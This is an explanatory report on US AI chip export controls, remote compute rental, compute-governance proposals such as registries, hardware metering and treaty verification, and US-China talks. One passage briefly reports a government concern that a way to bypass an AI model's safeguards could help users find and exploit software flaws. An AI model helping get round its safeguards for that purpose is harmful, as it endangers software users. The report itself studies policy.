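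A supplier does not need a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, provided that the supplier reports to BIS every month. The reports include the parties and their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date (National Law Review, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Johor as long as its supplier files these reports, while a Malaysian competitor must wait for BIS to decide on a licence. BIS says it chose the five countries because of the risk of diversion, and American companies do have more to lose from breaking US law, but the exemption also gives them a commercial advantage. They still need a licence under section 744.24 to equip a data centre in Johor that will rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

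In July 2026, a BIS rule (Federal Register, 2026) gave the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and approved companies licence-free access to AI chips, in line with a May 2025 cooperation agreement between the US and the UAE. According to Holland & Knight, the November rule requires a licence for shipments to the UAE unless every party is on the approved list. A company in Abu Dhabi therefore depends on US approval of the company itself, while one in Kuala Lumpur depends on approval of each sale unless its parent is American.

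### Renting chips inside the United States

Section 744.24 does not apply to data centres inside the United States, because it covers only exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. National Law Review notes that the note on customer checks refers to the "foreign data center", and that BIS's explanation refers to "data centers outside of the United States". A Chinese company can therefore rent 5,000 H100s in an American cloud company's Virginia data centre without anyone applying to BIS for a licence, but the cloud company would need a licence to ship that many to Frankfurt for the same customer.

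Other rules still limit what the American operator may do. Giving the customer's engineers controlled technology or source code is an export, or a deemed export if the engineers are in the United States. The regulations also forbid US persons to support certain weapons programmes and foreign military-intelligence agencies without a licence, even when they provide only a service. Whether these limits apply depends largely on what the operator knows, and BIS's new requirement to check customers' owners applies only to foreign data centres.

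The Commerce Department proposed a customer identification rule for American cloud companies in January 2024. The companies, and foreign firms reselling their services, would have had to verify the identity of each foreign customer and its owners. They would also have had to certify their procedures to the department every year and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department could also have restricted accounts from particular countries or people.

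The proposal relied on emergency powers. President Trump had issued an order in January 2021 against foreign hackers' use of American servers, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI added the reporting requirement for model training. The Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule, and Trump revoked the 2023 order on the first day of his second term.

In one respect, renting out chips in Virginia is less risky for the United States than selling them to Shanghai, because the operator can cut off a customer in minutes and American courts can order it to hand over its records. Neither is possible with a machine in China. That control helps only if the operator knows who the customer is. A Delaware shell company could rent the chips for a Chinese owner, and even the 2024 proposal might not have caught it, because the company would be American on paper.

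The November rule also gives Chinese companies a reason to move their rentals from Osaka or Johor to the United States. BIS has not said it wants this. In its press release, BIS describes the aim as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the controls.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would settle much of the legal uncertainty. It would amend the 2018 Act to let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. Since everything in the United States is subject to the EAR, this power could also cover chips in Virginia. BIS backed the bill, which has some support from both parties but has not become law.

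Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) infers that lawmakers would not have written the bill if BIS already had the authority. The bill suggests that BIS lacked the authority but doesn't prove it, since Congress sometimes confirms powers that an agency already has.

The doubt is greater for some parts of the November rule than for others. BIS has a strong legal basis for requiring a licence to ship a chip to a data centre that will serve Chinese companies, because this controls an export according to its end use, as many older controls do. Requiring a licence for a later change of use is more doubtful, because it treats a chip as transferred when the operator keeps it in the same rack and takes on a new customer. The weakest part is the requirement that existing data centres obtain a licence within 90 days, because neither the chip nor its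 use has changed. An operator in Osaka that challenged this part would have a good argument, but it would also be challenging the agency that decides whether it can buy more chips.

The provisions on overseas data centres in the December 2026 defence package may supply some of the missing authority if they become law.

### The letter to Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department had already gone further than the November rule, but for AI models rather than chips. On 12 June it sent Anthropic, the Californian developer of the Claude models, a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to the company's two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered every country and included foreign nationals living in the United States, even Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*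 (2026), the letter did not give specific details of the security concern.

Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. An export control thus stopped the domestic sale and use of an American product, which the chip rules never do.

The government was apparently worried about a way to bypass the models' safeguards that would have let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and also found in other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

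The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The department has often sent such letters to chip and equipment makers about particular Chinese customers. Just Security considers the method ordinary but the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

According to Mayer Brown, the letter cited two legal grounds. The first was a power in the 2018 Act to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a rule against supplying the military-intelligence agencies of particular countries, including China and Russia. A worldwide ban on access by foreigners is hard to derive from the second ground, because it applies only to those countries' agencies.

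The letter also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. A customer in Paris who types a question to Fable 5 receives an answer, but not the model's weights or source code. Under BIS's advice of 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on its website in June 2026, that customer received nothing controlled. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers.

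On 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a 30 June letter in which Commerce wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model. Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July, with tighter safeguards according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Commerce had lifted the requirement after 18 days, so the lawsuit may never produce a ruling on whether it was lawful.

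The theory behind the letter is hard to reconcile with the November rule. If a foreigner who gets answers from a model in an American data centre has received an export, then a foreigner who runs programs on the chips in that data centre would seem to have received one too. In November, however, BIS tied its control to the shipment of chips abroad and did not restrict American data centres. Section 744.24 still allows BIS to send such letters, informing individual companies that they need a licence to supply a particular foreign data centre.

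## What compute governance needs and what export rules supply

Under the November 2026 rule, BIS can find out who rents AI chips in Osaka, but it has no equivalent power to find out who rents them in Virginia. This gap is tolerable for an agency that licenses exports. It matters far more to people who want to govern AI in general through compute, because American developers do much of their largest training in the United States.

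### The case made in 2024

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest statement of the idea. Its 19 authors, who worked at OpenAI, universities and research institutes, argue that of the three technical inputs to an AI system (data, algorithms and compute), compute is the best place to intervene because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain. All four properties look somewhat weaker now than they did in 2024.

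When a company has no reason to hide large-scale training, it is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect that if a treaty banned large training runs, a violator would spread the work over many smaller sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. At peak 16-bit speed, one such site of H100s would need about 234 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Ten sites would need about 23 days if they could exchange data fast enough to work as one, which is the main difficulty.

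Compute is excludable because a seller can withhold a chip. But a buyer BIS turns down may be able to smuggle the chip or rent one like it, and BIS wrote the November rule because so many of these buyers had turned to renting.

Sastry and colleagues wrote that computing power is quantifiable, in that people can easily measure, report and verify it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an engineer's review of the proposals, accepts that it can be measured but disputes the claim about verification. The European Union, the United States and Britain relied on figures that developers reported themselves, and none had an independent technical way to check them.

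The AI chip supply chain is still very concentrated. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts one to three companies at many of its steps, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the goods that nuclear supplier states agree to control. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is under 4% of Nvidia's, so this still holds worldwide. The concentration is less useful against China, which now has its own supply chain.

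Sastry and colleagues argue that these properties mean governing compute could help a government see who is developing powerful AI (visibility), influence who gets the means to build it (allocation), and make people comply with rules (enforcement). Their examples include an international chip registry, a joint research megaproject and a requirement that several parties approve a risky training run. They disagree among themselves about which of these they would want.

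They also list reasons for caution. Some dangerous models are narrow and need little compute, better algorithms lower the compute a given ability requires, and controls can threaten privacy and concentrate power. They therefore recommend leaving small-scale compute alone and revisiting the thresholds periodically. BIS has followed neither recommendation consistently. The 4,800 TPP threshold dates from 2022, and a Malaysian hospital group's single server of eight H200s now needs a licence.

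### Knowing who has compute

Licensing gives BIS a lot of information about chips sold abroad. Applications name the buyer and the quantity, suppliers of American-owned data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil file monthly reports, and exporters must be able to show whom a foreign data centre serves. These requirements don't cover sales within the United States.

The federal government once set out to collect such information at home. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Belfield groups the order's duties into four kinds: notifying the government before a training run above that threshold, describing the security around the run, reporting large data centres and large cloud jobs for foreign customers, and sharing the results of safety tests.

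In September 2024 BIS proposed to turn the order into a standing duty. Under the proposal, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), companies would have reported every quarter, and the reports would have covered their plans for the following six months. A cluster counted if it could perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second and its links carried at least 300 gigabits a second. At the H100's 16-bit speed, the threshold in chips is:

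10²⁰ ÷ (9.895 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 101,000

Counting 8-bit operations halves the domestic threshold to about 50,500 H100s. At full speed, a cluster of this size would reach 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days. BIS now requires a licence to equip a foreign data centre that provides 758 H100s to Chinese companies. The domestic threshold was more than 60 times as high, and crossing it would have required only filing a form.

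The two regimes also use different measures. TPP rates a chip's speed, which the seller knows and an auditor can check. The 10²⁶ threshold applies to the total computation that went into one model, which depends on how long the chips ran and what they were doing, and only the operator knows that. Speed is enough for an export agency, but a regulator worried about a particular model needs the total and has so far had to rely on the developer to report it.

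The reporting duty was separate from export law. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* traces it to the 2023 order and the Defense Production Act. BIS's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have placed it among the agency's surveys of American industry. BIS gave broader reasons for the duty than it gives for chip controls. It wanted to know whether the models were reliable and could withstand cyberattacks, as well as whether foreign adversaries or non-state actors might misuse them.

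President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS finalized the rule. BIS kept its survey power but was no longer instructed to use it for this purpose.

California then used the same threshold in a different kind of law. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Most of the duties apply only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. These companies must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that the count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by stopping a run early and continuing it under another name. A state department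 must review the definitions every year, as National Law Review notes, and may recommend changes. The California Legislature's *SB 53* also protects whistleblowers, who may be the best check on a developer's own count of its training operations.

SB 53 gives California some information about models but almost none about chips, because a cloud company with 200,000 H100s that trains no models itself is not a frontier developer, and neither is a reseller. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold one-tenth of SB 53's, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. A company that sells such a model in Europe must notify the European Commission, so an American developer may have to tell the Commission about a training run that, since the repeal, it need not report to BIS.

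Cloud companies already hold much of the missing information. They record chip-hours, power use and network traffic for billing, and Ansari rates the use of these records for monitoring as deployable now. Ansari also cites software that recognised AI training from such signals with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has tested it systematically against customers who try to disguise their work, and it does worse when a customer splits a job among several providers. Within the United States the obstacle is legal, since no general rule requires the companies to hand over the records.

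### Deciding who gets it: the AI Diffusion Rule

With the AI Diffusion Rule, issued a week before it left office, the Biden administration came closer than any other government has to allocating compute across the world. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cited an intelligence assessment that AI models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. BIS also wanted trusted users abroad to benefit from AI. It therefore required a licence to export AI chips anywhere, then waived the requirement or rationed chips depending on the country.

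Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) describes three tiers. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, whose companies kept almost unrestricted access. Tier 3 was Macau and the D:5 countries, which remained under existing restrictions. Every other country was in Tier 2, including Israel, Singapore and several members of NATO and the EU. A company's tier depended on its headquarters and ultimate parent as well as its address, so an Indian-owned data centre in Frankfurt was not treated as German.

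The rationing happened in Tier 2. BIS set the main limits in TPP, and the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) converted them into numbers of advanced GPUs, at a rate that matches the H100's TPP of 15,832.

| Who could receive chips | Limit | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One Tier 2 buyer, without a licence | 26.9 million TPP a year | about 1,700 |
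| One Tier 2 country, with a presumption of approval | 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 | about 50,000 |
| The same country after a security agreement with Washington | double | about 100,000 |
| An approved operator from a Tier 2 country | a quota over two years, separate from the country's | up to 320,000 |
| An approved operator from a Tier 1 country | a share of its own compute | depends on its size |

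Under the shares in the last row, an approved operator could place at most 25% of its AI compute outside Tier 1 and at most 7% in any single Tier 2 country. An American operator also had to keep at least 50% in the United States. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s, for example, would have had to keep at least 500,000 at home. It could have placed up to 250,000 in Tier 2, with no more than 70,000 in a single country such as Malaysia, and the rest in partner countries such as Japan. That 70,000 is more than the basic cap for all of Malaysia, so the easiest way for a Tier 2 country to get a lot of compute was to host an American company's chips.

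The quotas were also meant to keep other countries behind. According to Gibson Dunn, BIS explained that the caps would keep Tier 2 operators' clusters about 12 months, or one chip generation, behind the size needed for the most advanced models. The exceptions were available only to those who did not rent compute to Tier 3 customers for training advanced models. The rule's control on model weights did not cover published weights or closed models weaker than the best model with published weights.

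The rule allocated compute crudely, with the same cap for India as for Iceland. Over three years, a Tier 2 country's basic allowance was enough for at most one cluster of the size that BIS had proposed requiring American companies to report. But the rule spared small buyers, as Sastry and colleagues had recommended. A university in Kuala Lumpur could have bought 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.

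Opposition to the rule was widespread outside Tier 3. Nvidia and AMD argued that the limits would push countries towards Chinese suppliers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told senators that the rule had sent "a message to 120 nations" that they could not count on American AI. The European Commission complained that some EU members had been demoted to the second tier, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*.

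In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. So nobody knows whether the caps would have worked, or how much evasion they would have caused. The evidence covers only how the affected companies and governments reacted beforehand. A year after the announcement, GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) concluded that the decision not to enforce was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

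The Commerce Department considered a second worldwide scheme early in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, which draws on Reuters, describes a draft tiered by cluster size. Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have received quick approval. Larger buyers would have had to admit American inspectors, and anyone planning 200,000 or more chips in one country would have had to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States. The department withdrew the draft in March, and an unnamed official said it had never moved past an early stage.

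When BIS finally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November, it also removed the exception for small orders, as Holland & Knight notes. The rules are now looser for most countries and tighter for a few. A Polish company can buy 100,000 H100s without a licence if no Chinese customers are involved, while the university in Kuala Lumpur needs a licence for a single chip. WilmerHale points out that the new threshold for renting to Chinese companies, 12 million TPP, is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule let one buyer import freely.

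Export rules have come closest to governing chips inside the United States with the requirement that American operators keep half of their compute in the country. Gibson Dunn finds no precedent for this requirement in the regulations. But it only set a minimum, which a company could meet by building more data centres in the United States. BIS did not try to decide which American companies should have the chips or for what purpose. The January 2026 conditions on H200 sales put American customers ahead of Chinese ones, but Nvidia decides which American customers wait.

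### Enforcing limits in the chip

BIS enforces its limits abroad mainly by blocking chip exports. Once a chip has arrived, BIS can fine people and block their next order. It cannot block chip sales within the United States, and the June 2026 letter to Anthropic stopped domestic use of two models only as a side effect. Many writers on compute governance want to build the limits into the hardware so that they work wherever the chip is.

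Export thresholds are a simple hardware limit that caps the speed of the chips a company may ship. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) calls this limit static because it applies to the whole chip all the time, which does not help a government that wants people to run advanced models. The paper proposes a chip that runs at full speed until there is a reason to slow it, with a control that the AI model running on the chip cannot reach. Such a mechanism would be as useful in the United States as abroad.

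Ansari sorts 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to working. Those that count or limit a chip's operations, for which there are three competing designs, rank near the bottom, in the class that still needs research.

- Many small locks. Engineers scatter up to 10,000 security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Every block holds an allowance that falls as the chip works. When it runs out, the block stops a part of the circuit that the chip cannot do without, until a regulator sends a new licence with a valid digital signature. The blocks would take up at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of an H100.
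- One guard. A separate "guarantee processor" sits with the AI chip in a sealed enclosure and watches all the data and instructions that pass in and out. Engineers can protect one enclosure more easily than 10,000 blocks, but if it fails everything fails, and nobody has published what it would cost in speed.
- Existing counters. The H100 already counts its own operations for engineers who want to tune it. Using those counters would be cheapest, but an owner can get at them through the chip's firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest choice against anyone determined to cheat.

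Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such metering, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If the work began in January 2027, that would happen between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. By then, Chinese plants may be making enough chips that a standard set by Nvidia and TSMC no longer covers the market.

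*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the problem is instead persuading anyone to adopt the technology. On this view, manufacturers would accept auditable chips in return for access to more markets, and governments would prefer such chips to a blunt embargo. That is plausible for location checks, which Nvidia already demands of some foreign buyers, but hard to believe for metering, because no secure design exists yet.

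How secure the hardware has to be depends on who might attack it. A Chinese laboratory with a smuggled H200 can cut the chip open. A cloud company in Virginia would risk a great deal by tampering with a counter, because it has employees who might talk, as well as lawyers and shareholders. Ansari suggests adapted counters for domestic regulation in the near term, and sealed processors where the stakes are higher. The adapted counters, which are closest to ready, would therefore work best inside the United States. Export law gives officials no power to require them there, and the Chip Security Act would not change that.

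### What four proposals ask of a chip in Texas

Under present export rules, a company that made an AI chip wholly in Arizona in 2029 would be free to sell it to a data centre in Texas. Four sets of proposals would change that, to very different degrees.

Belfield would start with domestic law. The plant would give the chip a unique number and enter it in a registry. The Texas company could buy a few such chips freely, but it could build up the very large numbers needed for frontier training only if it submitted to oversight. It would have to tell the government before a large run, assess the risks much as a nuclear plant operator makes a safety case, and perhaps wait for approval. It would also have to report how it used its chips. An auditor could check these reports by sending a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared run would not answer in time, and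 the auditor would learn nothing about the content of the work.

An international agency would then certify each country's regime, and under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries without certification could not import advanced chips. Belfield models this proposal on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and sees today's export controls as its beginning.

The threat behind the agreement is the loss of chip supply, which would hurt Brazil badly and the United States less. The United States is exposed as long as its data centres rely on chips from Taiwan, but each packaging line that opens in Arizona reduces that exposure, so American participation would have to rest on Congress wanting the rules for their own sake. Belfield also admits that the plan assumes the best models will keep needing more compute, up to perhaps 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, which only five to ten companies could afford.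 The case would be much weaker if better algorithms or training across scattered sites broke that trend.

Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examine how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with a treaty. They would track chips from the factory because the buildings that house them are easier to conceal. Inspectors would watch the Arizona plant or count the chips already installed, then make sure none left. At a private data centre in Texas, this could mean foreign inspectors and security cameras, or chips with built-in location verification.

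A chip's location does not show what it is doing, so the authors add what they call compute accounting. For example, a site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, enough at peak 16-bit speed for about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations. If inspectors can confirm what the chips were doing for 95% of that time, the remaining 3.6 million chip-hours allow about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, far too few for a secret run of 10²⁶. But the unconfirmed hours add up, and after eight months they would be enough. Confirming the work is also difficult, because it may involve rerunning part of it in a data centre that both governments trust, which the authors call "a tall order".

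Their alternative is to limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links to one another but only a very slow link to the outside, fast enough to answer users' questions and far too slow to train a large model together with other groups. This needs little new technology and no access to the company's code. It would severely restrict the Texas company, whose general-purpose data centre could then only run finished models. Scher and Thiergart note that many of their methods would also serve domestic regulation, where the adversary is a company and weaker evidence would be enough.

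Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) go furthest in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, proposing a "Compute Pause Button" that could halt all training above a set number of operations. Some of them come from groups that campaign for such a pause. Like the other proposals, theirs includes a global registry and customer checks, but it adds production quotas, so the Arizona plant might not be allowed to make the chip at all. If it did, the chip would carry a tamper-proof cap on its operations and would need periodic licences to keep working. These limits would apply regardless of whether the owner was American or had behaved well. An expert panel would watch for models that match earlier ones on broad tests while using less compute, and would lower the threshold as algorithms improved.

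The same paper cites a forecast that leading developers could cross critical danger thresholds in 2027 or 2028. If that forecast and the estimate Ansari cites are both right, chips with built-in caps would arrive years too late. The quotas, the registry and the licences could be ready sooner because they need hardly any new engineering, though they do need new laws in several countries. The paper does not claim that governments are willing to pass those laws.

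*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives a fuller plan for the "one guard" design, with a guarantee processor that rival governments would all trust. Cameras and staff from each major bloc would monitor the plants that make and install the processors, including those in the United States. An independent party would test every processor. If the governments could not agree on a design, the chip might carry two processors, one from each bloc, and lock itself when their outputs differed. The Arizona chip would have to go through all this before reaching Texas, because a guarantee that covered only exported chips would give China no assurance about American ones.

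Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a cheat slips *n* altered devices into production and inspectors sample a fraction *p*, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 1,000 altered devices and *p* = 0.001, the chance of detecting at least one is 63%. With 5,000 it is over 99%, so a state trying to equip a secret cluster would probably be caught. With a single device it is 0.1%, and Aarne and Petrie note that one compromised device may be enough to steal a powerful model. They want several other layers of checks because sampling is much better at keeping the chip count accurate than at protecting any particular model.

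Older chips are a further problem. In their view, ordinary gaming hardware could probably be exempt, but data-centre chips without a guarantee processor would have to be registered so that nobody could stockpile them for a hidden cluster. This group includes every data-centre AI chip Nvidia has sold so far. BIS has some record of those sold abroad, at least where the sale required a licence or a report. For those in American data centres, the register would have to start from the companies' own records.

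## Do chip export controls help or hinder compute governance?

People who want to govern AI through compute disagree about export controls. Some see the controls as the first working part of a wider system. Others think they make such a system less likely, because they push China to make its own chips and tie compute governance to its rivalry with the United States. Some also worry that officials might use the same tools inside the United States, which would give the government a power over computing that it has never had.

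### Building on the controls

Belfield describes the October 2022 rules as the start of a non-proliferation regime for advanced chips. The argument is that chips go out of date so quickly that a country can't rely on a stockpile. It has to keep buying to avoid falling behind, and suppliers can set a condition on each purchase. BIS now mostly asks whether the buyer has a Chinese parent and whether the chips might end up in China. Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, exporters would instead ask whether the buyer's country oversees its AI developers. Belfield thinks this would be less hostile to China than the current rules, because a Chinese government that accepted checks could get the best chips again.

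The controls have also given governments a working definition of an AI chip. Aarne and Petrie call the US entry, 3A090, a "useful real world proof of concept" for an international agreement, though they would not copy its exact thresholds. Belfield cites an estimate that the relevant chips make up less than 1% of those from the most advanced manufacturing processes and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so a definition can exclude almost every chip. BIS has learned from Nvidia's A800 and H800 how companies design around a definition, and treaty drafters could use that experience.

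Al Ramiah and colleagues value export controls because they can prevent a dangerous build-up of compute. They would give the job to an international body modelled on the Wassenaar Arrangement. That arrangement did not stop the United States from raising its limit on computer exports on its own in 2002, so it is a weak precedent for binding the country that matters most. Scher and Thiergart also see a benefit in keeping large amounts of compute in fewer countries, because fewer governments would then have to join an agreement. They add that if the United States kept its lead through strong export controls and very strong security for model weights, it could govern the most advanced AI for a while through domestic regulation alone.

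Ansari accepts that export controls are ready to use and suit relations between two rival states, but considers them of little use for regulating a country's own developers. Ansari would start with domestic regulation, then add enforcement between pairs of states, and finally a treaty. The federal government has built much of the enforcement between states but dropped most of its part of domestic regulation. Nuclear trade rules could rely on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was about ten years old when the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricted exports to countries outside its safeguards. No agency can yet certify that a country oversees its AI developers, so exporters could not apply Belfield's condition today.

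The plan also needs controls that deny chips to those who do not qualify. Belfield judged in 2024 that the controls mostly worked and that diversion was small. But the Hindustan Times article *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Chinese companies got nearly a quarter of their AI compute by renting it remotely and another fifth from smuggled chips. If that is right, they got more than two-fifths of their compute by bypassing the controls.

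Early reactions to the November 2026 rule suggest the United States still had considerable leverage once BIS restricted renting, though some companies may find other suppliers. Tencent's president said the company would take longer to develop a future model. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance, and at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in South-east Asia, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Belfield's plan depends on such leverage, but BIS has so far used it to deny compute to Chinese companies and has not asked any foreign government for safety rules in return.

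### Pushing China to build its own supply

Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, argues that the controls are creating the competitor they were meant to hold back. Daniel Castro is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose supporters include companies. His main point is that a company cannot build a billion-dollar business on a product that may disappear with the next change in regulation, so Chinese firms that once preferred Nvidia have invested in suppliers they can rely on, above all Huawei.

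Chinese buyers switching to domestic chips affects compute governance as well as Nvidia's sales. An American-led register would not list a chip that SMIC made for Huawei. Nvidia could not install a location check on it, and the US government could not withhold the next generation from its owner. Belfield's condition could not influence buyers that switch permanently.

Unpredictable rules may do as much damage as strict ones. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls recent American policy "inconsistent and mercurial", citing the reversals over the AI Diffusion Rule and the H200. Washington also blocked the H20 in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. A Chinese company could reasonably conclude that permission to buy one chip is little assurance that it will be able to buy the next.

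Woodward and Rogoyski cite satellite navigation as a precedent. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Russia revived its own system, and both China and America's European allies built theirs, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. If American assurances did not satisfy allies, the published conditions of a Secure Chips Agreement might not satisfy China either, although they would give it less reason to develop alternatives than the present rules do.

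The market figures seem to support Castro only in part, because the foreign share of the market can fall even if Chinese firms make no more chips. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market will fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. Suppose Chinese buyers got 66 domestic chips and 34 foreign ones in 2025. If domestic output stayed at 66 and foreign sales halved to 17, the foreign share would drop to about 20%. Huawei's output is growing, but the figures reflect the loss of foreign chips as well as the rise of Chinese ones.

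Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, argues that the controls will have more effect over time. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, he says Huawei's best chip has about a fifth of the performance of Nvidia's best. Under Huawei's own published plans, he says, the gap will grow to 17 times within two years. Since leading models keep needing more compute, he thinks China may not have enough by 2027 or 2028 to train one in a reasonable time, unless the United States sells it a lot of chips. McGuire helped make the policy he is defending, but China's shortage of memory also supports his argument. CXMT, China's main hope for high-bandwidth memory, makes a generation that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of that output is usable.

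Against this, Castro notes that Chinese models have kept improving, and Hindustan Times puts them only about six months behind American ones. But if Chinese developers obtained more than two-fifths of their compute by renting and smuggling, this progress does not show what they could do with domestic chips alone. The November rule makes 2027 a better test. Alibaba's chief executive says the company is already training the next generation of its Qwen models on its own chips, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026).

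Ansari describes a model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls speed up the rival's innovation, very loose ones leave room for evasion, and the best policy lies in between. The model does not show whether the American rules are too strict or too loose. Castro and McGuire agree that the controls gave China a stronger reason to make its own chips, but disagree about how soon it can. A delay helps compute governance only if governments reach an agreement before it ends.

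### Working with China on safety

Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the controls in a January 2023 essay, but by 2026 he had come to think they had a hidden drawback. He distinguishes the danger of a powerful China from the danger of criminals or terrorists with powerful AI. The United States cannot deal with the second danger alone, because Chinese developers publish the weights of strong models and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Mallaby argues that treating China as the enemy over chips makes it harder to get China's help with the second danger.

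Mallaby would not give up the controls unilaterally, but he told The Wire China that he would consider loosening them in exchange for a non-proliferation agreement under which the US and Chinese governments would review models before release. He had just spent eight days in China, where he had about 30 conversations about AI and people raised safety without prompting. He also said the translator of his book had warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but accelerating AI development.

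McGuire answers that managing AI jointly with China would be "profoundly more risky" than keeping an American lead. He says Chinese officials regard arms control as something the United States used to make the Soviet Union lose the Cold War. But he also cites a case of limited cooperation between enemies, the locks American engineers developed to prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without a code. The two superpowers quietly cooperated on them because neither wanted a thief or a rogue officer to use such a weapon. He favours talking to China about AI but doubts it will agree to much.

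*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, goes further than Mallaby and argues that American policy has blocked progress towards an international safety regime and will continue to do so. Events in 2026 count against the strongest version of this claim. At their September summit, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI, although most chip controls were still in force. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said his side had taken national security controls "off the table", and neither government's account of the summit mentioned the controls. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Korea Times that Beijing had grown more confident in its own chips. If so, China's progress in making chips may have made talks easier while weakening the American bargaining position.

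The November rule tested the arrangement again. A day after BIS released it, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Trump and Xi still discussed AI in Shenzhen later that month. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

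The controls have not prevented cooperation, but the cooperation has been modest. A channel for reporting accidents requires far less trust than foreign cameras in an Arizona chip plant. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, McGuire thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support at present. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes an earlier understanding in which each government restrained its use of AI for its own reasons and merely announced this at a leaders' meeting. Agreements like that can coexist with chip controls because neither side has to rely on the other's goodwill.

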